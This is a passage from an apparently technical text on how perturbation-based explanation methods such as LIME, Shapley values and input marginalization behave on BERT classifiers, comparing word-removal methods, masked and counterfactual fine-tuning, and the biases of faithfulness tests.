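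The other class is linear models that use TF-IDF, a standard way to represent a text as one number per vocabulary word, which is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection. For these models, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times the product of its TF-IDF value and its coefficient in the model. The factor is above 1 because the software rescales each text's numbers to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. A reader who knows the coefficients can check the explanation against them. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a comparison of sentiment classifiers, the linear model's SHAP values were also the products of TF-IDF values and coefficients. The fine-tuned transformers had no such coefficients, so SHAP had to mask parts of each sentence and rerun the models.

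Part of the analysis applies to BERT. Once the text and the removal method are fixed, BERT's output is a bounded function of which words remain, so the scores still converge and the formula still gives their limits. But the proofs that the scores are meaningful concern models whose only input is TF-IDF values. These values don't record word order, so "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" are the same input.

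Interactions between words are a further obstacle. Mardaoui and Garreau's result for trees relies on models that return 1 when a certain set of words is present. For a fixed text, any classifier's output is a weighted sum of such models, but for BERT the sum can have as many terms as there are sets of words, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. For example, if the "not good" classifier gave "good" alone a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, adding "good" would raise the probability by 0.2 without "not" and lower it by 0.2 with "not". The Shapley value of "good" would then be exactly zero, as would its score in an equally weighted linear fit, even though adding the word always changes the output.

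Garreau and two other colleagues have since moved one step closer to BERT. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier with a single layer of self-attention, *K* heads and a linear output, which reads its verdict from the [CLS] position. If all the words in the text are different, the LIME score of the word at position *j* is approximately

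$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} W^{(i)}\left(\alpha_j^{(i)} v_j^{(i)} - \tilde\alpha_j^{(i)}\tilde v_j^{(i)}\right)$$

For head *i*, $\alpha_j$ is the attention from [CLS] to the word, $v_j$ is the word's value vector (not the output *v* used above), and $W$ contains the output layer's weights. The symbols with a tilde are the same quantities for a text made up entirely of [UNK], the token for unknown words that LIME substitutes for removed ones. The score is what the word contributes to the output, minus what an unknown word would contribute in its place. Lopardo and colleagues see this as an advantage of LIME over reading off attention weights directly. If the output layer cancels a word's value vector, the word has no influence however much attention it receives, and the part of the score that measures its contribution is also zero. A word that the model treats like [UNK]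 also scores near zero, so the scores depend on the choice of replacement token.

The formula matched LIME's actual output well on a review of 99 tokens, but the theorem assumes a model with one layer, no feed-forward network and a single token for every word, and BERT does not meet these conditions. Lopardo and colleagues leave open how removing words interacts with splitting them into pieces, and warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. Stronger guarantees exist for continuous inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a variant of LIME gives similar explanations for similar inputs, but this variant adds small random noise to continuous numbers, whereas a word is either in the text or not.

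The most important difference from BERT is in the value vectors. With a single layer, $v_j$ depends only on the word and its position, so it stays the same whichever other words LIME removes. From BERT's second layer onwards, removing one word changes the value vectors of the others.

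## Deleting and masking words

BERT has no input that means "no word here", so a program that removes a word has to either close the gap or put another token in its place. Because tokens attend to each other, both choices can change the representation of every remaining word. Most of the resulting texts are also unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A word's score may therefore partly reflect how the classifier responds to the deletion or replacement itself.

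### What BERT receives when a word is missing

Suppose an explanation removes "slow" from "The service was slow but the food was wonderful". With [CLS] as the first token, "slow" is in position 5 and "but" in position 6.

Deleting the word closes the gap, so BERT receives "The service was but the food was wonderful". Every later token moves up one place and gets a different position vector, and nothing in the input marks the missing word. Replacing the word with [MASK] in position 5 keeps the other tokens in their places. However, [MASK] has its own learned vector, and each layer computes a key and a value for it as for any other token. The other tokens can attend to it, so it contributes to the output. The padding token and the unknown-word token work the same way but have different vectors.

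Another option is to set the word's vector to zero. BERT's input also includes a position vector and a segment vector, so the word's position still has a key and a value.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced a method that leaves "slow" in the text but stops other tokens from attending to it. If $m_j$ is 0 for a removed token and 1 for any other, the attention weights become

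$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k\,\alpha_{ik}}$$

Suppose [CLS] gives 0.5 of its attention to "wonderful", 0.3 to "food" and 0.2 to everything else. Blocking attention to "wonderful" raises the share of "food" to 0.6 and the share of everything else to 0.4. If [MASK] replaced "wonderful" instead, some of the attention would go to [MASK]. Blocking attention to a word is the same as deleting it, except that the remaining tokens keep their original position vectors.

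| Removal method | In position 5 | Position of "but" | Can other tokens attend to position 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "but" | 5 | Yes |
| [MASK] | the vector for [MASK] | 6 | Yes |
| Zero vector | position and segment only | 6 | Yes |
| Blocked attention | "slow" | 6 | No |

All four methods work on tokens. Some programs instead change the characters of the text before the tokenizer runs, which can change how the text is split. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this for DNABERT-2, a BERT-style model for DNA. The tokenizer split sequences of 512 letters into 111.5 tokens on average, but into 445.9 after a program replaced 300 of the letters with N, the letter for an unknown base. The change in output therefore reflected both the lost information and the new segmentation. The risk is milder in English text. BERT's tokenizer splits a made-up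 filler word such as "UNKWORDZ", which the Anchors software can use, into several tokens because the word is not in its vocabulary.

### How unusual the altered texts are

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on text in which only about 12% of tokens were [MASK], and never more than 15% in one text. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no [MASK] tokens and adjusts every parameter, so the classifier may lose some of what it learned about [MASK] in pretraining.

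Explanation methods often remove far more than 15% of a text's words. With LIME's default settings, 85% of the altered versions of a text with 20 distinct words lack more than 15% of them. Even after weighting, these versions make up about 69% of the total weight in LIME's regression. Computing Shapley values also requires nearly empty texts, and sufficiency tests may keep only one word in twenty.

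The other removal methods have the same problem. No ordinary token has a zero vector. Classifiers normally block attention only to the padding after a short text, so they aren't trained on sentences with blocked tokens in the middle. Deletion is the most natural method when only one word is missing, since people do leave out words when they type, but a review with half its words deleted doesn't resemble a normal review.

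BERT seems to handle missing words better than models without masked pretraining. In *MASE* (2025), a BERT classifier lost accuracy more slowly than an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, as the top-scored words were masked. The paper says this is consistent with BERT's pretraining, but also takes it to mean that BERT relies on more words. The result can't distinguish between these explanations.

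A text with no words left may not produce a neutral output either. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) masked tokens in a DNA classifier by multiplying their vectors by numbers between zero and one. The classifier averaged the final vectors of all tokens instead of using [CLS]. Even with the whole sequence masked, it did not spread probability evenly over the classes. To fix this, they had to apply the mask again just before the averaging step, which they report is unnecessary for classifiers that use [CLS]. This matters for Shapley values because they depend on the output for an empty text.

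### Why the random seed can affect an explanation

The remove-and-retrain test addresses the worry that accuracy may drop because the input is unfamiliar rather than because words are missing. Hase and colleagues think this worry is too weak an argument when the aim is to explain one trained model. Replacing the words caused that model's output to change, even if the altered text was unfamiliar to it. A model trained on such text would be a different model.

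Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect word scores to show how the model has learned to treat words as evidence. The scores should then depend on the training data and how the training procedure used that data. They should not depend on the random seed, which sets the initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples, or on the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before it learns from the data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys something other than what people expect.

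Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain any prediction, the program replaces the only word with [MASK], so every score depends on the model's output for [MASK] alone. But [MASK] never appears in the dictionary, so the training data cannot have taught the model what to output for it. With invented numbers, two training runs could give identical probabilities of "positive" for every word and still produce different explanations:

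| Word | Probability of "positive" in both runs | Score if [MASK] gets 0.30 | Score if [MASK] gets 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.95 | +0.65 | +0.25 |
| "fine" | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| "slow" | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

"Fine" counts as positive evidence in the first run and negative evidence in the second, although the two models agree about every word in the dictionary.

This answers the objection without denying it. Each score accurately measures how one model responds to [MASK], but most readers would think it measures what the model learned about "fine". The same applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also depend on outputs for altered texts.

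However, the example is extreme. In a long review with one [MASK], most of the input is ordinary text, and the classifier also starts from pretrained weights that contain information about [MASK]. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are sensitive to the seed even on ordinary inputs, so masked inputs differ from these only in degree. They leave measuring the influence of seeds and priors on explanations to future work. Their argument explains how the scores could mislead people, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

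### Five removal methods compared

Some removal methods may disturb BERT less than others. Hase and colleagues tested the four methods above and a fifth, which fills the gaps with words generated by another language model and averages the resulting predictions. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with ten random seeds on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

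They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, choosing them in the same way for each removal method, and measured how much accuracy fell. Since each method removed the same amount of text, they attributed differences in accuracy to the method. They treated a smaller fall as a sign that the altered texts were less out-of-distribution.

Blocked attention and [MASK] did best. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the better of the two had a maximum lead of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points over the third-best method. On SST-2, the zero vector was as much as 10.5 points worse than [MASK] for BERT, and deletion was as much as 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend blocked attention or [MASK] for classifiers fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Their recommendation does not include deletion, the usual choice with LIME.

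Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, but the comparison was uneven. For the other four methods, the researchers altered each text in ten random ways and took the majority prediction. For averaging, they altered each text only once because the method required so much computation. A majority vote tends to cancel random errors, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

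Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unusual a text is, since a classifier could perform worse on deleted text simply because it has less information. Deleting words hides where the gaps were, while using [MASK] or blocking attention preserves the positions of the remaining words.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues' main remedy, which they call counterfactual training, is to fine-tune the classifier on texts with missing tokens as well as on the originals. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, choosing both the share and the tokens at random. The classifier therefore learns what to predict from partial texts, so they are no longer new to it when someone explains its predictions.

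They tested this on SNLI with BERT-base and four of the removal methods, leaving out the averaging method because it takes too much computation. Accuracy on altered texts was up to 22.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. The only significant difference they report was 2.2 points, between blocked attention and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. They consider deletion as acceptable as [MASK] or blocked attention when the model has had counterfactual training.

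Accuracy on complete texts fell slightly, by 0.7 points on average across six datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Evidence Inference (results of clinical trials) | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.9% | 92.4% |
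| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 69.0% | 67.8% |

Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label "positive" on a review that has lost 95% of its words, including everything positive. They argue that the best possible model would estimate how likely each label is from the remaining words, taking into account that the missing ones could have changed the answer. A model learns to do this by training on many examples with their original labels. With all the words gone, its estimate for each label would ideally match how common that label is, which is a reasonable meaning for "no information".

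Random gaps still differ from the gaps an explanation method would choose. Training on real explanations would reduce this difference, but could require up to a thousand times as many model runs. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last round of training, and some of the resulting scores were close to those of ordinary models. They also say they cannot guarantee that counterfactual training removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

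The developer has to decide to use counterfactual training before deploying the classifier, because applying it afterwards produces a new classifier, whose explanations may not hold for the old one.

### Random search against LIME

Hase and colleagues also used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to compare LIME with methods that search directly for a set of words with a good score. The simplest of these, random search, tries random sets of a given size and keeps the best one. All the methods, including LIME, removed words the same way, by blocking attention, and each explained 500 test texts per dataset.

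On five datasets, with ordinary and counterfactual training, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. The largest gap was on SNLI with ordinary fine-tuning, where the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 20.0 percentage points when it received only the words LIME had selected, but rose by 1.5 points when it received only the words from random search. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, beating random search on three of the five datasets with ordinary models and on four with counterfactually trained ones.

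Random search had two advantages over LIME in this test. First, it directly optimised the score that the test measured, while LIME fitted a linear model meant to describe the effect of every word. Second, it could run the model more times. The test averages the results for explanations of four sizes, and random search could use 1,000 runs for each size, whereas LIME used one set of 996 runs to rank the words for all four. In a supplementary comparison with 250 runs per size, random search still had the better sufficiency score in seven of the same ten cases, though some of the differences were small. The extra runs were therefore only part of the reason for LIME's poor results.

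Even 1,000 attempts cover very few of the roughly 75 million ways to keep 5 tokens out of 100. If so few random attempts can find a set that preserves the prediction, many such sets probably exist, and there is no reason to think the model relied on the one the search returned. Hase and colleagues discuss a model that counts whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient set would return a single 8, even though the model counted all the digits. They reply that the problem is the search criterion, and that searching would still be useful with a better one. That is a fair defence of searching, but it also means that an explanation can score well on sufficiency while leaving out some of what the model used.

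Parallel local search was the best method Hase and colleagues tested. It starts from ten random sets of words. At each step it tries a nearby set, usually by swapping a kept word for a removed one, and accepts the change if the score improves. It was the only method that consistently beat random search, and it beat LIME by up to 20.8 points, for comprehensiveness on BoolQ. On texts short enough to check every possible set, it came within 0.01 points of the best possible score, while LIME was about 3 to 4 points behind. It also performed best in experiments with RoBERTa on two datasets.

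Counterfactual training often made the scores worse. For random search on BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the altered texts are unlike its training data. If so, part of the original 55.8 came from finding inputs the classifier had not been trained to handle. A high comprehensiveness score for an ordinary BERT classifier is therefore weaker evidence of a faithful explanation than it appears. They argue that it would be a mistake to choose ordinary training because its models look "more easily explained".

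### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea further for RoBERTa. Counterfactual training uses four fixed shares of remaining tokens, whereas an explanation or a test may remove any share. Their method, masked fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and leave half of them unchanged.
2. For each example in the other half, draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%.
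3. Replace each token with [MASK] with that probability, and keep the original label.
4. Update the model on the whole batch.
5. To decide when to stop training, measure performance on two copies of the validation data, one intact and one randomly masked.

Leaving half of the training examples unchanged preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. When the researchers masked every example, performance fell and training often became unstable. They tested the method on 16 datasets with RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, using five seeds each. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase detection, question answering and diagnosis from medical notes. Performance on unmasked text did not decline, although RoBERTa-large sometimes failed to learn two synthetic question-answering tasks. Training also took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

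To test whether the models could handle missing words, Madsen and colleagues first masked all of the text. Only its length remained, so a model should do at least as well as always picking the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, and masked fine-tuning brought them up to it. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare RoBERTa for heavily masked texts, and that a simple change to the training can fix this.

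For partly masked texts there is no such baseline, so they used MaSF, a statistical test that other researchers had developed for image models. The test first runs the classifier on masked validation texts. For each number in the model's internal vectors, it records the largest value across the tokens of each text, which gives the usual range of these maximums. It then computes the same maximums for a new masked text and converts each one into a p-value that measures how extreme it is. Thousands of checks would produce many false alarms, so the test combines the p-values within each layer, then across layers, and finally across all the test texts. A combined p-value below 0.05 indicates that the texts are out-of-distribution.

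Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately with the masks from each explanation method, because results for random masks may not hold for masks that an explanation has chosen. Only masked fine-tuning consistently passed. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on BoolQ did not completely erase what the model had learned about [MASK], because the training set was small. Some models with masked fine-tuning failed when every token was masked, even though their accuracy was as expected. The researchers attribute these failures to the test, which had few fully masked texts for comparison. They also note that a pass means only that the test found no sign of a problem, which does not prove that the inputs are in-distribution.

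They could then test explanations without retraining the model for each one. Their procedure masks the highest-scored tokens, for example the top tenth, recalculates the scores for the masked text, masks the next tenth, and so on until every token is masked. Recalculating helps with redundancy, because "delicious" may become important only once "wonderful" is masked. The explanation counts as faithful if accuracy falls faster than with random masking, and the area between the two accuracy curves measures the difference.

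The table gives the results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2. Signed scores show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction, while absolute scores show only the size of its effect. Beam search builds an order for masking the tokens, keeping the ten most promising partial orders at each step. Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients instead of removing words.

| Method | Area between the curves (%) | Relative area (%) |
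|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 187.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 105.6 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 54.9 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 45.3 |

The relative area compares each result with an imaginary explanation that immediately reduces accuracy to its fully masked level, which is the accuracy when every word is masked. Signed methods can exceed 100% because they remove the evidence for the right label first and leave the evidence against it. The classifier then tends to choose the wrong label, and its accuracy falls below the fully masked level.

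Leave-one-out did much better than integrated gradients on SST-2, and beam search did better still. But both leave-one-out and beam search replace words with [MASK], as the test does, and beam search also optimises the quantity that the test measures. The advantage also varies between tasks. On bAbI-2, a synthetic task with questions about short stories, signed leave-one-out had an area of 40.2% and signed integrated gradients 40.3%. The study covered nine explanation methods but not LIME or Shapley values, so it doesn't show how much either would gain from masked fine-tuning.

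Madsen and colleagues argue that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but they did not measure the faithfulness of the same explanation methods with ordinary fine-tuning. They say this measurement would be invalid because masked inputs would be out-of-distribution for the model. As indirect evidence, they compare their results with those of an earlier test that retrains the model after each round of masking. On SST-2, absolute integrated gradients had a relative area of 45.3% with masked fine-tuning and 32.9% in the earlier test. However, the earlier test shares the weaknesses of remove-and-retrain, and the researchers call the comparison imperfect. They have shown that masked fine-tuning makes it possible to test explanations by masking, but their claim that it also makes explanations more faithful, though plausible, is unproven.

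### When removing a word is a valid test

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, turns this reasoning into a general requirement. It defines a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, within a chosen margin of error. The second, validity, is that the change belongs to a "training-supported intervention family", which means that the model's training must have included such altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

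They argue that perturbation methods usually fail the second condition because zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are out of distribution. They say the 2024 work solved this problem for fine-tuning, and they extend the solution to pretraining with Steerling-8B, a generative model that learns to restore text in which any share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked.

For BERT, the condition rules out LIME and Shapley values with [MASK] if the classifier had only ordinary fine-tuning. Leave-one-out is a borderline case, because one [MASK] in a long text is within the range of BERT's pretraining, but the classifier never learned to classify such texts. After masked fine-tuning, all three methods satisfy the condition as long as they use [MASK]. They would not satisfy it if they deleted words instead, because the classifier's training contained no deletions.

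The condition is a proposal about what should count as valid, and experiments can't prove it right. It may be too strict, since a model can give sensible outputs for inputs it wasn't trained on. But a developer can check it from the training procedure alone, without guessing how unusual a text is for the model.

Explanation methods can disagree even when the model's outputs on altered texts are meaningful. In the earlier "not good" example, adding the leave-one-out scores implies that removing both words would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 1.1, which is impossible. Training the model on all four versions of the text would make its outputs meaningful, but the effect of removing both words still wouldn't equal the sum of their separate effects.

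Including [MASK] in fine-tuning may not be enough to make masking a reliable test if the token has a different role there. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) studied BERT classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts. For one classifier, they added "Patient has diagnosis [MASK]" to the end of every transcript and read the diagnosis from the word BERT predicted for [MASK]. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 80.8% for a standard [CLS] classifier. They then used integrated gradients to find the tokens that most supported a dementia diagnosis, and masked them. Masking the top 5% lowered the predicted probability of dementia by less than 0.01 in the [MASK] classifier and by 0.03 in the [CLS] classifier. Masking the top 50% raised it by 0.03 in the [MASK] classifier and lowered it by less than 0.01 in the [CLS] classifier.

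This could mean that the scores were wrong, that the models responded oddly to heavy masking, or both. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that their results at 50% may partly reflect distribution shift. The test set had only 48 transcripts, so the details may not generalise. But the study shows that the problem from 2021 still makes results about BERT hard to interpret.

For a classifier already in use, there may be a cheaper remedy than retraining. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, look at how removing parts of the input shifts a model's predictions towards certain classes. If *p* is the share of texts that the model assigns to each class when they are complete, and *q* is the share after random removals, they measure the bias as

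$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels 50% of the complete reviews positive but 80% of the altered ones, the bias is about 0.19. A bias of zero would mean that removing words left the overall proportions unchanged.

MCal, a method by Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its raw outputs *z* with a linear formula, $Wz + b$. It learns *W* and *b* from pairs of complete and altered inputs, so that the corrected output for an altered input matches the prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. With two classes, it has only six numbers to learn. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did.

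The tests on text used Llama 3.1, a generative model, so it is unclear how well MCal would work for BERT. The correction can reverse a general drift towards "positive", but it is too simple to repair an odd response to one particular combination of missing words. For a new BERT classifier, masked fine-tuning has better evidence and requires few resources. Both approaches still give the classifier texts with gaps, whereas *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text.

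## Replacing words with plausible alternatives

When a method replaces a word with another, the classifier always receives a complete sentence. The score compares the original word with its replacements, so it depends on which replacements the method uses and how it weights them.

### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, try every word that could plausibly stand in the gap and average the classifier's outputs. To score token *i*, their method puts [MASK] in its place and runs a pretrained BERT model, which gives every token *w* in the vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The method then inserts each candidate into the text, runs the classifier *f*, and computes

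$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token *i*, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with *w* in its place. The score is the difference between $f(x)$ and this average, which Kim and colleagues express in log odds. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) presented the same idea a few months earlier, using probabilities instead. Only the pretrained model receives [MASK], which it learned to handle during pretraining.

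In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement lowers the weighted average by just 0.001.

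Harbecke and Alt explain a RoBERTa classifier's verdict on "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which it correctly labels negative. They drew 100 replacements for "forced" from BERT, including these:

| Replacement | Times drawn | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "familiar" | 9 | 1.00 |
| "warm" | 4 | 0.0007 |
| "ancient" | 3 | 0.07 |
| "cold" | 3 | 1.00 |
| "wonderful" | 2 | 0.0003 |

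The 16 most frequent replacements account for 43 of the 100 draws, and the average probability of "negative" over those 43 is about 0.55. On these draws alone, "forced" would score about 0.45. Deleting "forced" gives it a low score, presumably because "condescending" is enough to keep the sentence negative. The two scores differ because the replacements "warm" and "wonderful" can push the classifier towards "positive", while an empty space does not.

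The two kinds of score often differ. Harbecke and Alt found that the scores had an average correlation of 0.60 on sentence pairs, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on a task where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. A low correlation is expected on the last task because deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical. These correlations don't indicate which method is more faithful.

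Trying all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary for every position would be slow. Kim and colleagues skip tokens with a probability below 0.00001, which leaves 791 on average and barely changes the scores.

The scores also depend on the language model that fills the gap. When Kim and colleagues trained theirs, a BERT model, further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier had not changed, so the drop can't reflect a change in how it used either word.

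### Testing with deletions and with BERT's words

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization by replacing the words it scored highest, up to 20% of the text, with words drawn from BERT and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Input marginalization did better than replacing words with the padding token or the unknown-word token. They did not compare it with deleting words.

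Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) added that comparison in *Double Trouble*. They fine-tuned BERT classifiers on three datasets: film reviews of about 20 tokens, sentence pairs of about 24, and reading-comprehension passages of about 299. They used six tests, though not all of them on every dataset. Two measure how far the classifier's confidence falls as the top-scored words are either deleted or replaced with BERT's most likely word. The table shows the average confidence during this process, so lower is better.

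| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the way the method does. Pham and colleagues conclude that the original result gave a false impression of how accurate input marginalization is, and that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias. A comparison between explanation methods therefore means little if only one of them removes words the way the test does.

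The remove-and-retrain test should reduce this bias, because the new classifier learns from the altered texts. Pham and colleagues ran two versions of it on film reviews, one that deletes words and one that replaces them using BERT. Deleting the top-scored 10% of words gave an accuracy of 74.59% with leave-one-out and 76.22% with input marginalization. Lower accuracy is better in this test, so leave-one-out did better. Deleting random words left accuracy at 89.22%, so both methods found words that mattered.

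That was the only statistically significant difference in six comparisons (p = 0.037), and one such result in six could easily be luck. The test gives no reason to prefer input marginalization, but it is only weak evidence that leave-one-out is better.

Two more tests favoured leave-one-out. Its top words overlapped more than input marginalization's with the words human annotators had marked, especially in the long passages, though this shows only that an explanation is plausible. In the other test, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should greatly change any explanation of the classifier. On film reviews, 71% of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization.

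Their version of input marginalization used only BERT's ten most likely candidates for each word. It performed almost the same as the original method in the confidence tests, but the two versions' scores had an average correlation of only 0.72. The original method may therefore not give exactly the same results.

### Why "stepping" scores near zero

One film review calls a movie "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". With "stepping" masked, BERT gives that same word a probability of 0.979, so the average consists almost entirely of the classifier's output for the original sentence. If $p_i$ is the probability of the original word and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is the weighted average output for all other candidates, then

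$$f(x) - \bar f_i = (1 - p_i)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The last factor can't exceed 1 in size, so the score of "stepping" must lie between −0.021 and 0.021. This would be true even of a classifier that relied only on "stepping". Scores based on log odds can exceed this limit when the classifier's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because log odds magnify small differences in probability there.

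The problem affects many words. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of tokens in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in the long passages. In those cases, BERT assigned the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, and a probability of 0.81 limits the score to 0.19.

Excluding the original word from the average would not solve this. BERT's next suggestions for the gap before "stone" are "rolling" and "casting", with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.002, so the classifier would again receive strange sentences. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may work better on phrases. Kim and colleagues had already worked out how to do this for two tokens. They mask both, have BERT fill one gap, and then have it fill the other given that choice. Masking both words of "stepping stone" leaves BERT with far less information about the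 original phrase.

### Why filling the gaps helped LIME

Pham and colleagues also combined BERT with LIME. BERT filled all the gaps in each altered text with the words it predicted as most likely before the text went to the classifier. In the remove-and-retrain test with deletion, this lowered accuracy from 75.51% to 73.99% with the top 10% of words removed, and from 77.45% to 70.82% with the top 30% removed. The change helped in all nine combinations of removal method and share of words removed, though in one by less than 0.1 percentage points. Agreement with human annotators fell slightly.

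Their explanation is that LIME's altered texts needed more repair. Deleting one token lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. LIME removes half the words on average, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Hase and colleagues got poor results from averaging over suggested words, but they measured accuracy on randomly altered texts rather than the quality of explanations.

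Predictable words are probably also less of a problem for LIME. Under its default sampling, two thirds of the altered texts that lack "stepping" also lack "stone", so BERT often can't restore the phrase. But when BERT does restore a word, LIME's regression still counts it as absent, which pulls the word's score towards zero.

### What the model uses and what a word adds

The near-zero score for "stepping" correctly measures what the word adds to what the context already implies, but not what the classifier would do without the word.

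The same ambiguity affects Shapley values, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses for tabular data. An interventional calculation draws the replacement for a missing feature without regard to the remaining features, while an observational one draws replacements that fit them, as input marginalization does. According to the paper, neither is right in general, and the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the interventional version as giving credit only to features the model uses.

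A hypothetical classifier shows how much the answers can differ. It returns 1 if "stone" is in the text and 0 otherwise, so it ignores "stepping". Suppose BERT restores a missing "stone" with probability 0.98 when "stepping" is present and 0.02 when both words are missing.

| Method | "stepping" | "stone" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deleting words | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, averaging over BERT's words | 0 | 0.02 |
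| Shapley value, deleting words | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, averaging over BERT's words | 0.48 | 0.50 |

When BERT chooses the replacement words, leave-one-out gives almost no credit to "stone", the only word the classifier uses. The Shapley value gives nearly half the credit to "stepping", which the classifier ignores, because BERT is likely to predict "stone" after "stepping". Both results correctly describe what the words add to the context, but they would badly mislead someone checking the classifier for shortcuts.

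A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a director's name should therefore measure what happens without the name, even if the other words make it predictable. The same applies when comparing two classifiers or predicting the effect of an edit. The thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports a causal argument for this approach, that removing a word is an intervention and so should break the link between the replacement and the remaining words. Deleting a single word is often good enough, judging by the small drop in accuracy it caused in Pham and colleagues' tests.

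When we are interested in the information a text conveys, it is better to ask what a word adds to its context. For example, someone blacking out words to hide a person's diagnosis needs to know whether the rest of the document reveals it. If it does, the hidden words add little, even if a classifier relies on them heavily. Comparing a word with its likely alternatives can also reveal nuances. In one film review, Kim and colleagues' method showed that "bit" counted against a negative verdict by softening "disappointing", where a more typical word might have been "very". Replacing "bit" with the padding token did not reveal this.

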